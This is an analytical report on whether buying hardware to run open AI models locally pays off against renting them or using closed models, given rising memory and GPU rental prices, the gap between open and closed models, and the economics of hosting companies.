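Knoop and Holtmann tested cheaper hardware more carefully. They ran four open models on three of NVIDIA's consumer graphics cards, which they rented, and measured speed, delay and power use in 79 configurations. They compared the cost with that of four closed models and calculated break-even times against three of them. The cheapest of the three was GPT-5 nano, at a blended $0.23 per million tokens. Compared with GPT-5 nano, a $2,000 RTX 5090 breaks even in 292 days at 30 million tokens a day, but takes 24 years at 1 million tokens a day. A $500 card breaks even in 73 days at the higher volume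 and six years at the lower one.

Knoop and Holtmann describe 30 million tokens a day as moderate use for a small team or department. That is about 22 million words, or more than a million per person on a team of twenty. People chatting with a model will not use nearly that many, but agents that work through documents all day might.

They also overstate how much long documents lengthen the break-even time. They warn of an increase of 5 to 30 times, which is roughly how much the electricity per token goes up, but electricity is a small part of the total cost. By their own formula, prompts of 8,000 tokens lengthen the 292 days to only about 330. Their blended price also assumes that the model reads as many tokens as it writes, although in this test it read at least 16 for each one it wrote. A service would charge for all that reading, so the buyer would save more than they calculate.

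Hardware sellers make the same comparison. AMD's *Agent Computers* says that the company's Ryzen AI Halo desktop can save up to $750 a month compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and break even around the sixth month. AMD also describes a larger desktop that produces 18 million tokens a day, or 540 million a month. Renting an open model for that work at $0.50 per million tokens would cost $270 a month. AMD estimates the electricity at about $65 a month, so the owner would save roughly $205.

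### A study that compares the same model

In a fairer comparison, Wani and colleagues ran six open models on a server with eight NVIDIA B300 accelerators and compared the cost per token with what hosted services charge for the same models. The server costs $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. Owning it was 2.0 to 25.6 times cheaper per token than using the hosted services.

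This assumes that the server is always full. Dividing the cost of owning by the rental price gives the share of the time that it has to be busy to match renting:

| Model | Rented, per million tokens | Owned, at full load | Share of time the server must be busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | $3.60 | $0.142 | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $3.60 | $0.181 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | $2.15 | $0.162 | 8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.30 | $0.067 | 22% |
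| Qwen3-32B | $0.52 | $0.196 | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.37 | $0.192 | 52% |

Four per cent of this server's capacity is still a lot of tokens, because the server is very fast. Its owner pays about $547 a day whether or not anyone uses it, so it must process 152 million tokens a day to match a rental price of $3.60 per million tokens, and 1.8 billion to match $0.30. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that renting may remain cheaper for organisations whose use is low or comes in bursts.

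The largest advantages of owning also depend on high rental prices. Qwen3.6-27B costs slightly less to run than Qwen3-32B, yet it rented for seven times as much. If another host offered it for $0.52, the advantage of owning would drop from 20 times to about three times. Wani and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink for newer models like this one as rental prices fall.

All three researchers work for Lenovo, which sells servers. But they published their prices and speeds, and the study is good evidence that a large organisation with steady work can save money by owning its hardware. It has little bearing on homes and small offices, which could never keep such a machine busy.

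### Why sharing is cheaper

A host's main advantage is that it has enough customers to keep its machines busy. This shows in the cost per token over five years of a DGX Spark compared with the Lenovo server, when both run a model with 27 billion parameters.

| Machine and use | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Lenovo's server, always full | $0.18 |
| Lenovo's server, half full | $0.36 |
| DGX Spark, non-stop, ten requests at once | $0.33 |
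| DGX Spark, non-stop, one request at a time | $1.66 |
| DGX Spark, one hour a day, one request at a time | $36 |

A fully used Spark desktop costs less than twice as much per token as a fully used server that is over 200 times the price. If one person uses the desktop for only an hour a day, each token costs about 100 times as much as when the desktop is fully used. The comparison with the server favors the Spark somewhat, because the server ran the model at 16 bits per parameter and the Spark's speeds assume 4, but idle time still affects the cost per token far more than the type of machine does.

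Measurements on real cards also show that a card produces more tokens per second when it handles more requests at once. Knoop and Holtmann ran Qwen3-8B on an RTX 5090 with prompts of about 2,000 tokens. The card generated 889 tokens a second in total with 16 simultaneous requests and 1,683 with 64. With 64 requests, each user still got 28 tokens a second, which is faster than people normally read, and the card used a third less electricity per token than with 16.

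Sharing also saves memory, which matters more as memory gets dearer. Suppose 1,000 people use a model whose weights take up 17 GB, and each has a conversation that takes up another 2.6 GB. On their own machines, they need 19.6 GB each, or 19.6 TB in total. If a host serves them and 50 are waiting for an answer at any one time, it needs one copy of the weights and 50 conversations:

*17 GB + 50 × 2.6 GB = 147 GB*

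Counterpoint's rise of $11.80 per gigabyte would cost each home user about $230 but the host only about $1.70 per customer. These figures are rough, since a host uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and also needs somewhere to store inactive conversations. But the shortage adds over a hundred times as much to a home user's memory bill as to the host's bill per customer.

An office can get part of the benefit by sharing one machine. Knoop and Holtmann suggest a $500 card for an internal chatbot with 5 to 15 people using it at the same time. With 16 requests at once, the card gave each user about 24 tokens a second. But an office is empty at night and at weekends, while a host can sell those hours to customers in other time zones.

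### A case where buying paid

One person with constant work can keep a machine busy. In *Ditching the cloud for local AI* (Tom's Hardware, June 2026), the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker describes a system that reads news feeds day and night and suggests stories to him. In March he bought a GMKtec mini PC with 96 GB of memory for about $2,000. It has since processed 20 to 50 million tokens a day, mostly with models of 9 billion parameters. He calculates that the same work on GPT-5.4-mini, which he considers comparable, would have cost about $1,500 over two months. At that rate, he would recover the machine's price in less than three months.

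His work suits a home machine unusually well. Most of the tokens are input, which the machine reads at about 300 a second, while it writes only 5 to 10 a second. It runs several requests in parallel, and he doesn't mind whether an answer takes two seconds or two minutes. He also doesn't need the best model, since he treats the results as a starting point. He had less success using his machines for coding agents.

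Like the studies, though, he compares his machine with a closed model, and closed models have since become much cheaper. The successor to GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. At those prices, his first machine's work would cost roughly $2 to $5.50 a day. A buyer would also pay more for the hardware now. GMKtec's 128 GB machine costs $3,500, and with electricity at about 30 cents a day, it would take two to five years to pay for itself.

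Stokel-Walker is betting that the big companies will raise their prices to satisfy investors. Prices for small models have not risen so far, but if they do, he will have a reason to keep his machines. He has since bought a second machine, with 128 GB, before hardware prices rose again. He still pays for subscriptions to hosted models, which he uses to fix problems with his own system.

David Heinemeier Hansson, a software developer and co-owner of the company behind Basecamp, reached the opposite conclusion with similar hardware. He found the models that run on his $2,000 Framework Desktop too weak for daily work, so he switched to a $500 mini PC and barely noticed the difference. Someone like him would get almost no benefit from spending the extra $1,500 on an AI-capable machine.

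### Who should still buy

The shortage has changed the comparison mostly for people who can keep a machine busy with many requests at once. The next table shows how many hours a day a 128 GB desktop must run, at 100 tokens a second in total, to pay for itself within three years.

| Rental price per million tokens | Machine at $1,999 | Machine at $3,449 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | 19 hours | Impossible (33 hours) |
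| $0.50 | 11 hours | 19 hours |
| $3.60 | 1.4 hours | 2.5 hours |

At a rental price of $0.50, a small firm could have justified buying the machine in 2025 by using it through a long but ordinary working day. Now the firm would also need to use it through most of the night. If hosts raise their prices too, the hours needed will fall again. For one person who sends one request at a time at 20 tokens a second, the shortage makes no difference at this rental price, because even at $1,999 the machine would have had to write about 5.5 million tokens a day to justify buying it, three times as many as it can.

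Buyers can also sell the machine later. If they get back half of the $3,449 after three years, the 19 hours fall to about nine. People who bought in 2025 have done well on resale value because new machines now cost much more. Buying today is riskier, because several forecasters expect memory prices to drop in 2028, which would also lower the value of used machines.

Many individuals pay for AI by subscription, so the token price matters little to them. Ackerman puts subscriptions at $20 to $200 a month. A new $6,000 AI laptop would cost as much as 25 years of the cheapest plan or two and a half years of the most expensive. He argues that buying may make more sense as companies lower subscription usage limits. This argument is most plausible for people already on a $200 plan, but they are also likely to want the best models.

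The decision is much easier for anyone who already owns a suitable machine, because the only cost to consider is electricity. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts. At its top speed of 105 tokens a second on Qwen3.8-27B, a million tokens cost about $0.18 in electricity at the US rate, compared with $0.50 from a host. The saving is small, and the hardware shortage doesn't affect it until the card needs replacing.

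Hardware for running larger models at home is a poor purchase at any recent price. TechRadar's *GEEKOM crams a 512GB AI brain into four mini PCs* describes a $16,000 set of linked machines that runs DeepSeek V4 Flash at 14.6 tokens a second, or 460 million tokens a year if it runs nonstop. Even if a host charged $1 per million tokens, the owner would save only $460 a year in rent, and electricity for the four machines would take most of that.

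Some firms cannot rent a model at any price because their clients forbid outside services. Spread over three years, the 128 GB desktop costs about $96 a month at $3,449, which is $40 a month more than at its launch price. A law firm will hardly notice the difference. Students, hobbyists and small charities are more likely to give up on buying one, because they have to pay the whole $3,449 at once and would leave the machine idle most of the time.

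## Whether smaller models make up for dearer memory

A buyer who pays 75% more for a machine can still get more for the money if the models that fit on it have improved enough. By April 2026, an open model small enough for a gaming PC, Qwen3.5-27B, matched a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Whether this makes up for the price of memory depends on which models the buyer wants to match. Matching last year's AI takes less memory every year, but running the leading open models takes more, and closed models keep improving.

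### How far the best open model trails

Raschka's figure of 93 days comes from the Progress Index, a scale on which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compares models released years apart. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337. Raschka identified Claude Fable 5.1, from 93 days earlier, as the first publicly available closed model to score at least 337. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

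A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November and 93 days a month later, though neither model had changed. Among earlier open models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95, so there is no clear trend.

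Epoch AI smooths this out by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It found a lag of about four months on its own combined index, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. To allow for noise, it recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag would be six months if they had to score higher outright.

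Developers can also train their models to do well on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Epoch AI accepts that its estimate is probably too low for this reason. Customers' tasks are more like the private tests, so a lag of more than half a year is a better guess for most customers than Raschka's three months.

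Predictions of when the gap will close have been inaccurate. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) fitted a line to the gap on one Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka counted a gap of 93 days. Dborin didn't believe the projection either. When he averaged 18 benchmarks, the gap was almost constant at just under five months. Much of the apparent progress came from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two.

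### What fits on one graphics card

Almost nobody has enough memory at home to run Ergo or Kimi K3, so the relevant lag for local inference is that of much smaller models. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models for a single RTX 5090 trailed the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. It calculated that the card could hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits, with room for 8,000 tokens of conversation, then fitted trend lines to the scores of both groups and measured the gap between them. The lag ranged from 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, to 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

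Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. It also allowed little memory for the conversation. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can produce 20,000 tokens at a time. By Epoch AI's estimate, the conversation would then take up about 16 GB instead of 7 GB, leaving room for a model of about 25 billion parameters.

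Newer scores suggest the lag is still in the same range. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists Nanbeige4.3-33B at 306 on the Progress Index and Qwen3.8-27B at 303, the two highest in that size range. Both are below Ergo's 323, so by Raschka's method they are at least 177 days behind. The best closed score has risen by about 45 points since Claude Fable 5 reached 323, or nearly eight points a month. At that pace, closed models would have passed 303 in late March, a little over eight months before December. Scores rise in jumps, so this estimate could easily be off by a month or two.

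Mozilla measures the loss in index points instead of time. In September it reported that the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that runs on one GPU scored 23 below. These gaps are hard to interpret because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in the index. In April GPT-5.5 scored 60 and Kimi K2.6 scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In June, on the next version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them 55 and 43, which doubled the gap although neither model had changed.

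Mozilla's figure of 23 points also looks too high. In August, Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the model had drawn level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Fable 5 had led the June version of the index with 60. If the index changed little over the summer, using one GPU meant giving up about eight points, and Mozilla was probably counting an older small model.

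Willison adds that Qwen3.8-27B was only one point behind GLM-5.2 on the index. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and had come out about two months earlier. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk on local AI, forecast that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. Either small models are improving much faster than an enthusiast like Osman expected, or the index overrates them. Tests on longer tasks suggest that overrating explains at least part of the result.

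### Small models in agents

The investor Tunguz writes in *Qwen 9B Matches Frontier Models* that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, matches Claude Opus 4.1 without any compromise on intelligence. His chart shows scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. But when Saad-Falcon and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B in an agent designed for Opus, the agent's accuracy on GAIA, a test of questions that take many steps, fell from 58% to 19%. Tuning the surrounding software to the small model raised accuracy to 41.5%. They conclude that GAIA requires more reasoning than a 9-billion-parameter model can deliver in any configuration.

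The researchers' best local system, which used the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 80.3% over eight tests, compared with 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The tests contain 508 tasks in writing, research, coding and scheduling, and the researchers ran each setup five times. They report that local models matched or beat the cloud on four of the eight tests, but this is weaker evidence because the comparison uses whichever of 11 local models scored best on each test. The remaining losses were mostly on GAIA, simulated telecom customer service and long research reports. GPT-5-mini graded the answers that had no fixed key, which the researchers list as a possible source of bias.

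At 4 bits, Qwen3.5-122B needs about 61 GB of memory, so it fits on a 128 GB desktop but not on an RTX 5090. Despite the 800-fold advantage in cost per query, the savings are small in dollars because each query to Claude Opus 4.6 cost only $0.009. At 100 queries a day, a $3,449 machine would take over ten years to pay for itself, even with free electricity. At the machine's 2025 price of $1,999, it would have taken about six years.

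Local models have nonetheless quickly become useful for some agent work. Couch (2026), in *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, tested models that he could comfortably run on his laptop as coding agents. Three models from four months earlier failed every time. In April, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5-35B each succeeded 90% of the time, while the closed models he tried, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. This is one person's test of one kind of work.

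### What the memory-saving techniques cost

Storing a model at 4 bits per parameter typically lowers its Intelligence Index score by 1 to 3 points, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face. One developer published a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, that keeps the most sensitive parts at 8 bits and stores most of the rest at about 2. The file is 80.8 GB, small enough for a 128 GB laptop, but the loss of quality is slightly larger than is typical at 4 bits.

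Most of the savings from quantization have already happened. Kimi K2 was a 1.03 TB download, and its successor, Kimi K2 Thinking, was 594 GB because Moonshot itself stored it with fewer bits, as Willison noted. Moonshot also trained Kimi K3 to work with most of its parameters at 4 bits, according to SGLang, a project that makes software for running models. Anyone who downloads such a model already has the small version, and Epoch AI warns that more extreme quantization significantly reduces quality.

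In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks the few groups of parameters, or experts, that the model uses for each token. Kimi K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts, so the model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This makes the model fast on a machine that can hold all of it. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives a speed of 40 to 60 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model that uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, on a MacBook that ran an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model at 8 to 12.

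On a smaller machine, the owner can leave the experts in slower memory or on the drive until the router picks them. *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4*, a blog post, describes trillion-parameter models running this way on a Mac with 96 GB. At 4 bits Kimi K3 reads about 52 GB for each token:

*52 GB ÷ 14 GB/s from a fast drive = 3.7 seconds per token*

An answer of 1,000 tokens would take about an hour. The actual speed would be somewhat higher, because some of the experts would already be in memory. With ordinary PC memory, at about 90 GB/s, the computer could produce nearly two tokens a second, but the owner would need 1.4 TB of that memory.

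Developers have also reduced the memory that a conversation takes up. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers replace the growing cache with a fixed-size table that the model overwrites as the conversation goes on. Qwen3.8-27B uses a similar design. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a model adapted from it that needs about 0.066 GB per thousand tokens, a quarter as much as the conventional 32-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. An RTX 5090 could therefore hold this model and a conversation of about 200,000 tokens.

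A fixed-size table cannot keep every detail of a growing text, which is presumably why Moonshot left a growing cache in the other 24 layers. There is little evidence on how much accuracy is lost with a fixed-size table. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several facts in a million-token text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says DeepSeek had redesigned that model to handle long contexts more efficiently, but the difference could equally come from training. On recent MacBooks, models also generate text 30% to 50% more slowly once the conversation passes about 10,000 tokens.

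### Larger models and longer tasks

While these techniques saved memory, the largest open models grew by about 2.6 times a year.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Memory at exactly 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 203 GB |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | About 1 trillion | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB |

Kimi K3 is an extreme case. It uses twice as many parameters per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it needs faster memory as well as more of it. Hyperstack (2026) lists other developers' flagship open models in July 2026, which ranged from Alibaba's, with 397 billion parameters, to DeepSeek's, with 1.6 trillion. Ergo has since been released with 1.1 trillion. But even the smallest flagship on the list would need about 200 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter.

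Reasoning models are also writing more, and Epoch AI found that their average output was growing fivefold a year. Small models depend heavily on this extra output. Qwen3.8-27B's Progress Index score drops from 303 to 262 when a user turns off its reasoning. Tunguz, in *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes Neither Does AI*, suggests that small models have memorised less and so have to work out more. At the speed ceilings in the earlier worked example, 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take about three minutes on an RTX 5090 and 21 minutes on a DGX Spark, so a smaller model saves memory partly by making the user wait longer.

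### Ability per dollar of memory

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* argues that models have improved far faster than hardware. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the score of the best open model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Intelligence Index, multiplying by an average of 2.2 each year. Counterpoint's average memory price rose about 4.5 times in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so a dollar of memory bought only about half as many points as a year earlier.

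This division doesn't mean much, though, because a model with 47 points isn't 4.7 times as useful as a model with 10. The memory required for a given level of ability is a better measure. In August 2025 gpt-oss-120B scored 33 and took up 63 GB. Eight months later Gemma 4 31B scored 39 and took up 17 GB. By late 2026 K2 Horizon 7B, with only 7 billion parameters, scored slightly higher than Gemma 4 31B on the Progress Index (263 to 254) and would take up about 4.4 GB in a common 4-bit format. In both steps, the memory required fell roughly sevenfold per year, faster than the price of memory rose.

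The next table applies Counterpoint's average prices to the memory for the parameters alone.

| What the buyer wants | 2025, at $3.40 a gigabyte | 2026, at $15.20 a gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| A model as able as gpt-oss-120B | 63 GB, $210 | 17 GB, $260 (Gemma 4 31B), or 4.4 GB, $70 (K2 Horizon 7B) |
| The best model for a 32 GB card | 32 GB, $110 | 32 GB, $490 |
| A leading open model | 500 GB, $1,700 (Kimi K2) | 1,400 GB, $21,300 (Kimi K3) |

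People satisfied with the AI of summer 2025 can now run it in memory that costs about the same as before or much less. But models that fit on a 32 GB card trail the best closed models by about as much as before, so anyone who wants to stay roughly eight months behind has to pay the whole price increase. Owning a copy of a leading open model now costs over twelve times as much as it did.

If memory prices rise by 8% to 31% in 2027, as TrendForce's forecast implies, small models will easily make up for the increase, even if the memory needed for a given ability falls only by half. Kimi K3's successors could still cost more to hold in memory. The sevenfold fall also rests on benchmark scores, and K2 Horizon 7B is smaller than the model that did so badly on GAIA.

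### Whether an ageing local model is enough

Much everyday use doesn't need the best model. *Stanford and Together AI researchers chart edge models performance* reports that smaller models on local machines answered about 88.7% of single chat and reasoning questions correctly relative to cloud systems. In *Model Release Exhaustion*, Tunguz looked at the most popular models on OpenRouter between November 2025 and May 2026. Models that scored more than 10% below the week's best handled 82% to 85% of the group's tokens. OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than most, and a cheap model may get many tokens because people give it long, dull jobs. Even so, people mostly didn't switch to a better model, though they could have by changing a setting.

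Smaller models that run on home machines do little to hold down what closed companies charge. Qwen3.8-27B matched GPT-5.6 Luna, but Luna's successor is so cheap that few home machines could run a model for less. OpenAI and Anthropic charge high prices for their largest models, and no model that fits on a home machine is nearly as capable.

A model that runs at home is much more useful when a provider refuses service. Customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June had no comparable model they could run on a gaming PC. Since August they have had Qwen3.8-27B, which scores at least 20 points lower on the Progress Index, a gap of two to three months of progress at the recent pace. A firm that used Claude Fable 5 to draft letters or answer questions about its own documents could probably carry on with the smaller model. A firm whose agents worked through long tasks would lose far more than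 the scores suggest.

People whom the shortage has kept on old computers have a weaker fallback. Their laptops are too small for Qwen3.8-27B but can hold K2 Horizon 7B, which they can download without buying anything. It scores about the same as Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning turned off. Until someone tests it inside an agent, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues did with Qwen3.5-9B, it is safer to assume that it can summarise and draft but cannot replace a closed model on longer work.

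## Whether companies that host open models escape the shortage

People whose computers are too small to run a good open model need a hosting company if they want a practical alternative to OpenAI or Anthropic. Hosts spread the cost of their machines over many customers, so higher memory prices add little to each customer's bill. But hosts have to buy or rent accelerators in the same market as the largest AI companies, and accelerators have been very scarce since late 2025.

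### How large the hosting market is

Some hosts have grown quickly during the shortage. In July 2026 Fireworks' *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR* put its volume at more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Fireworks (2026) gave 15 trillion as the figure a year earlier and said that its annual rate of revenue had grown fivefold, to over $1 billion. Together these figures show roughly what a token earns:

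*$1 billion ÷ (40 trillion tokens × 365) = about 7 cents per million tokens*

The same calculation for the year before gives less than 4 cents, so revenue per token nearly doubled. Customers may have moved to larger models or bought more training services, or Fireworks may have raised its prices. It found enough accelerators to serve nearly three times as many tokens.

The same growth appears on OpenRouter, where eight of the ten busiest models in August were open. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek overtook Google there in weekly requests that month, ending Google's 51-week lead. 第一财经's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens there in the second week of November, up from 15.8 trillion in mid-September.

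OpenRouter's figures exclude much of the hosting market, as well as direct sales by closed providers. Fireworks processed nearly five times as many tokens a week in July as OpenRouter's busiest model did in November, and says that over 95% of its tokens come from models that customers have specialised with their own data. Few of those models would appear on a public marketplace. Mozilla's broader estimate, that open models account for about a third of AI use, is probably a better guide.

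The comparison with OpenAI also favors Fireworks, because Cloutier and colleagues set Fireworks' July volume against the March volume of OpenAI's developer service and leave out ChatGPT.

### What accelerators cost to rent

Hosts that don't own their machines rent them from the large cloud companies or from neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out accelerators. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks the price of one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100 by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis also helps AI companies find machines, so it knows the market well and earns money from it.

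Other sources measure different prices. Tunguz follows an index of short-term prices for the newer B200. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) collects the prices that 75 providers advertise. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares advertised prices with those in actual deals.

| Price per accelerator per hour | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
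| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| H100, actual deals (EconoTimes) | – | $2.74 (October 2026) |
| H100, advertised (EconoTimes) | – | $3.53 (October 2026) |
| B200, short-term (Tunguz) | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (late April 2026) |
| Newest accelerators, advertised (Sarı) | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) |
| Accelerators from 2020–23, advertised (Sarı) | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) |

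The H100 went on sale in 2022, and most of the industry expected its rent to fall as better chips arrived. If the first two rows are comparable, its rent rose by about 60% in a year. On 17 November, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch.

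Kress also said that the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May, which sounds terrible for hosts. A host that rents H100s paid about 17% more per hour in October than in March. To keep its margin while selling tokens at 40% of the old price, it would need to get this many times more tokens from each hour:

*1.17 ÷ 0.4 = 2.9*

Better software and models that read less memory per token can provide some of the savings hosts need. The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no model gets cheaper, so the squeeze on any one host is probably smaller than the drop in the average price implies. Profit margins at companies that sell inference were already "famously bad" in 2025, before rents rose, according to SemiAnalysis.

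### Which hosts the rents hurt

By the Lenovo researchers' figures, a server with eight B300s costs its owner $547 a day, or about $2.85 an hour for each accelerator. A host that rented similar machines at Sarı's $5.45 an hour for each accelerator would pay 1.9 times as much per token. The next table applies this to the prices hosts charged for the models in May.

| Model | Price to customers, per million tokens | Cost on own server, always busy | Cost on rented machines, always busy | Share of time rented machines must be busy |
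|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.37 | $0.19 | $0.37 | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.52 | $0.20 | $0.37 | 72% |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.30 | $0.07 | $0.13 | 43% |
| Qwen3-235B | $2.15 | $0.16 | $0.31 | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | $3.60 | $0.14 | $0.27 | 8% |

A host that paid the advertised rent could make almost no profit on Gemma 4 31B, even if its chips were never idle. It would still have a wide margin on the two largest models. The last two columns are rough because advertised rents overstate what a host with a long contract pays, and Sarı's median mixes several kinds of chip.

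This pattern is fairly reassuring for open models as a check on the big AI companies. Small models are the easiest for people to run themselves, and closed companies already sell their own very cheaply. Large open models compete with the expensive closed ones, and a host of these models could absorb a further doubling of rents without raising its prices.

### Who gets the machines

Price matters less when no accelerators are available to rent. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found short-term rentals sold out for every type of accelerator. Half the providers it asked about 64 H100s or H200s had none available, some of the largest neoclouds no longer rented out single servers, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Some renters were subletting parts of their clusters.

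Memory prices indirectly made this worse. When DRAM prices jumped in January, server makers raised the price of AI servers by much more than the cost of their parts had risen. This made new clusters less profitable, and some operators delayed or abandoned them. So the memory shortage reduced the number of accelerators available to rent, even though the accelerators existed.

The AI companies hold most of the long contracts. SemiAnalysis describes four- or five-year deals in which a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic reserves a whole cluster, often of 24,000 to 48,000 accelerators. In many of these deals, a large cloud company leases the machines from a neocloud and sublets them to the AI company, because lenders trust the cloud company's credit. AI companies have also been renewing their leases on older chips, which keeps those chips off the market that smaller customers rent from.

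The scale is hard for a host to match. If Fireworks spent its entire revenue on H100s at October's $2.74 an hour, it could rent about 42,000 of them:

*$1 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ $2.74 = about 42,000*

That is roughly as many accelerators, of an older type, as one AI company reserves in a single deal.

Smaller buyers also face tougher terms. Some now agree to pay more than 20% of a long contract in advance, which SemiAnalysis says was unusual before. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some businesses were paying more than the current rate to lock in future capacity. Nvidia says it charges every customer the same price, but it ships first to those with a finished building and financing in place. It scrutinizes customers without an investment-grade credit rating more closely and may ask whether anyone has already committed to buy their computing power. A young host will often lack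 such commitments because it sells by the token to customers who can leave at any time. That freedom to leave is also what makes hosts useful as a check on concentrated AI power.

OpenAI gets much more help. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that will give OpenAI about 4.25 gigawatts of data-centre capacity on 20-year leases.

Supply appears to have improved since the spring. In mid-October, EconoTimes counted 36 H100 offers from 34 providers, so a small developer could probably find a few machines. The median advertised price was 29% above the price in actual deals, and a small customer is more likely to pay the advertised price.

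### DeepSeek's price rise

On 16 August DeepSeek raised the prices of its V4 models and began charging twice as much at busy times of day as at quiet ones. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) lists the old and new prices, and devtake (2026) gives V4-Pro's launch price.

| Output price per million tokens | At launch | Just before 16 August | Peak hours | Other hours |
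|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | $3.48 | $0.87 | $3.96 | $1.98 |
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $0.28 | $1.32 | $0.66 |

Mozilla's range of 2.3 to 4.6 times is for V4-Pro. V4-Flash's price rose slightly more, to between 2.4 and 4.7 times its old level. Peak pricing applies for only seven hours a day, so a customer who used V4-Pro evenly around the clock would pay about $2.56 on average, or 2.9 times the old price.

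Much of V4-Pro's increase reversed a discount. DeepSeek had cut the price by 75% as a promotion, then announced in May that the lower price would stay. It abandoned the lower price eleven weeks after the promotion was due to end. The new price is only 14% above the launch price at peak times and is 43% below it at other times. Mozilla is right that this was the first rise in an open model's list price, but it would have had little effect on customers who budgeted at the launch price.

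DeepSeek said it was changing prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". Others have suggested different motives. TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026) attributes the increase to the popularity of DeepSeek's cheap models. Semafor's *DeepSeek warns of price increase* (2026) attributes it to pressure to start making money, and Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Announces API Price Hike* (2026) interprets it mainly as a way to secure funds. DeepSeek was raising money at the time and preparing to go public.

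DeepSeek's pricing schedule fits a shortage of machines. Peak hours are 9 to 12 in the morning and 2 to 6 in the afternoon in Beijing, when Chinese offices are at work, so American offices mostly pay the lower rate. A company that only wanted more revenue would have less reason to charge less off-peak. But even the off-peak price is more than double the old one. Congestion can't explain that increase, since DeepSeek presumably has machines to spare at those hours. The old price was probably too low to cover DeepSeek's costs, or its investors wanted more income.

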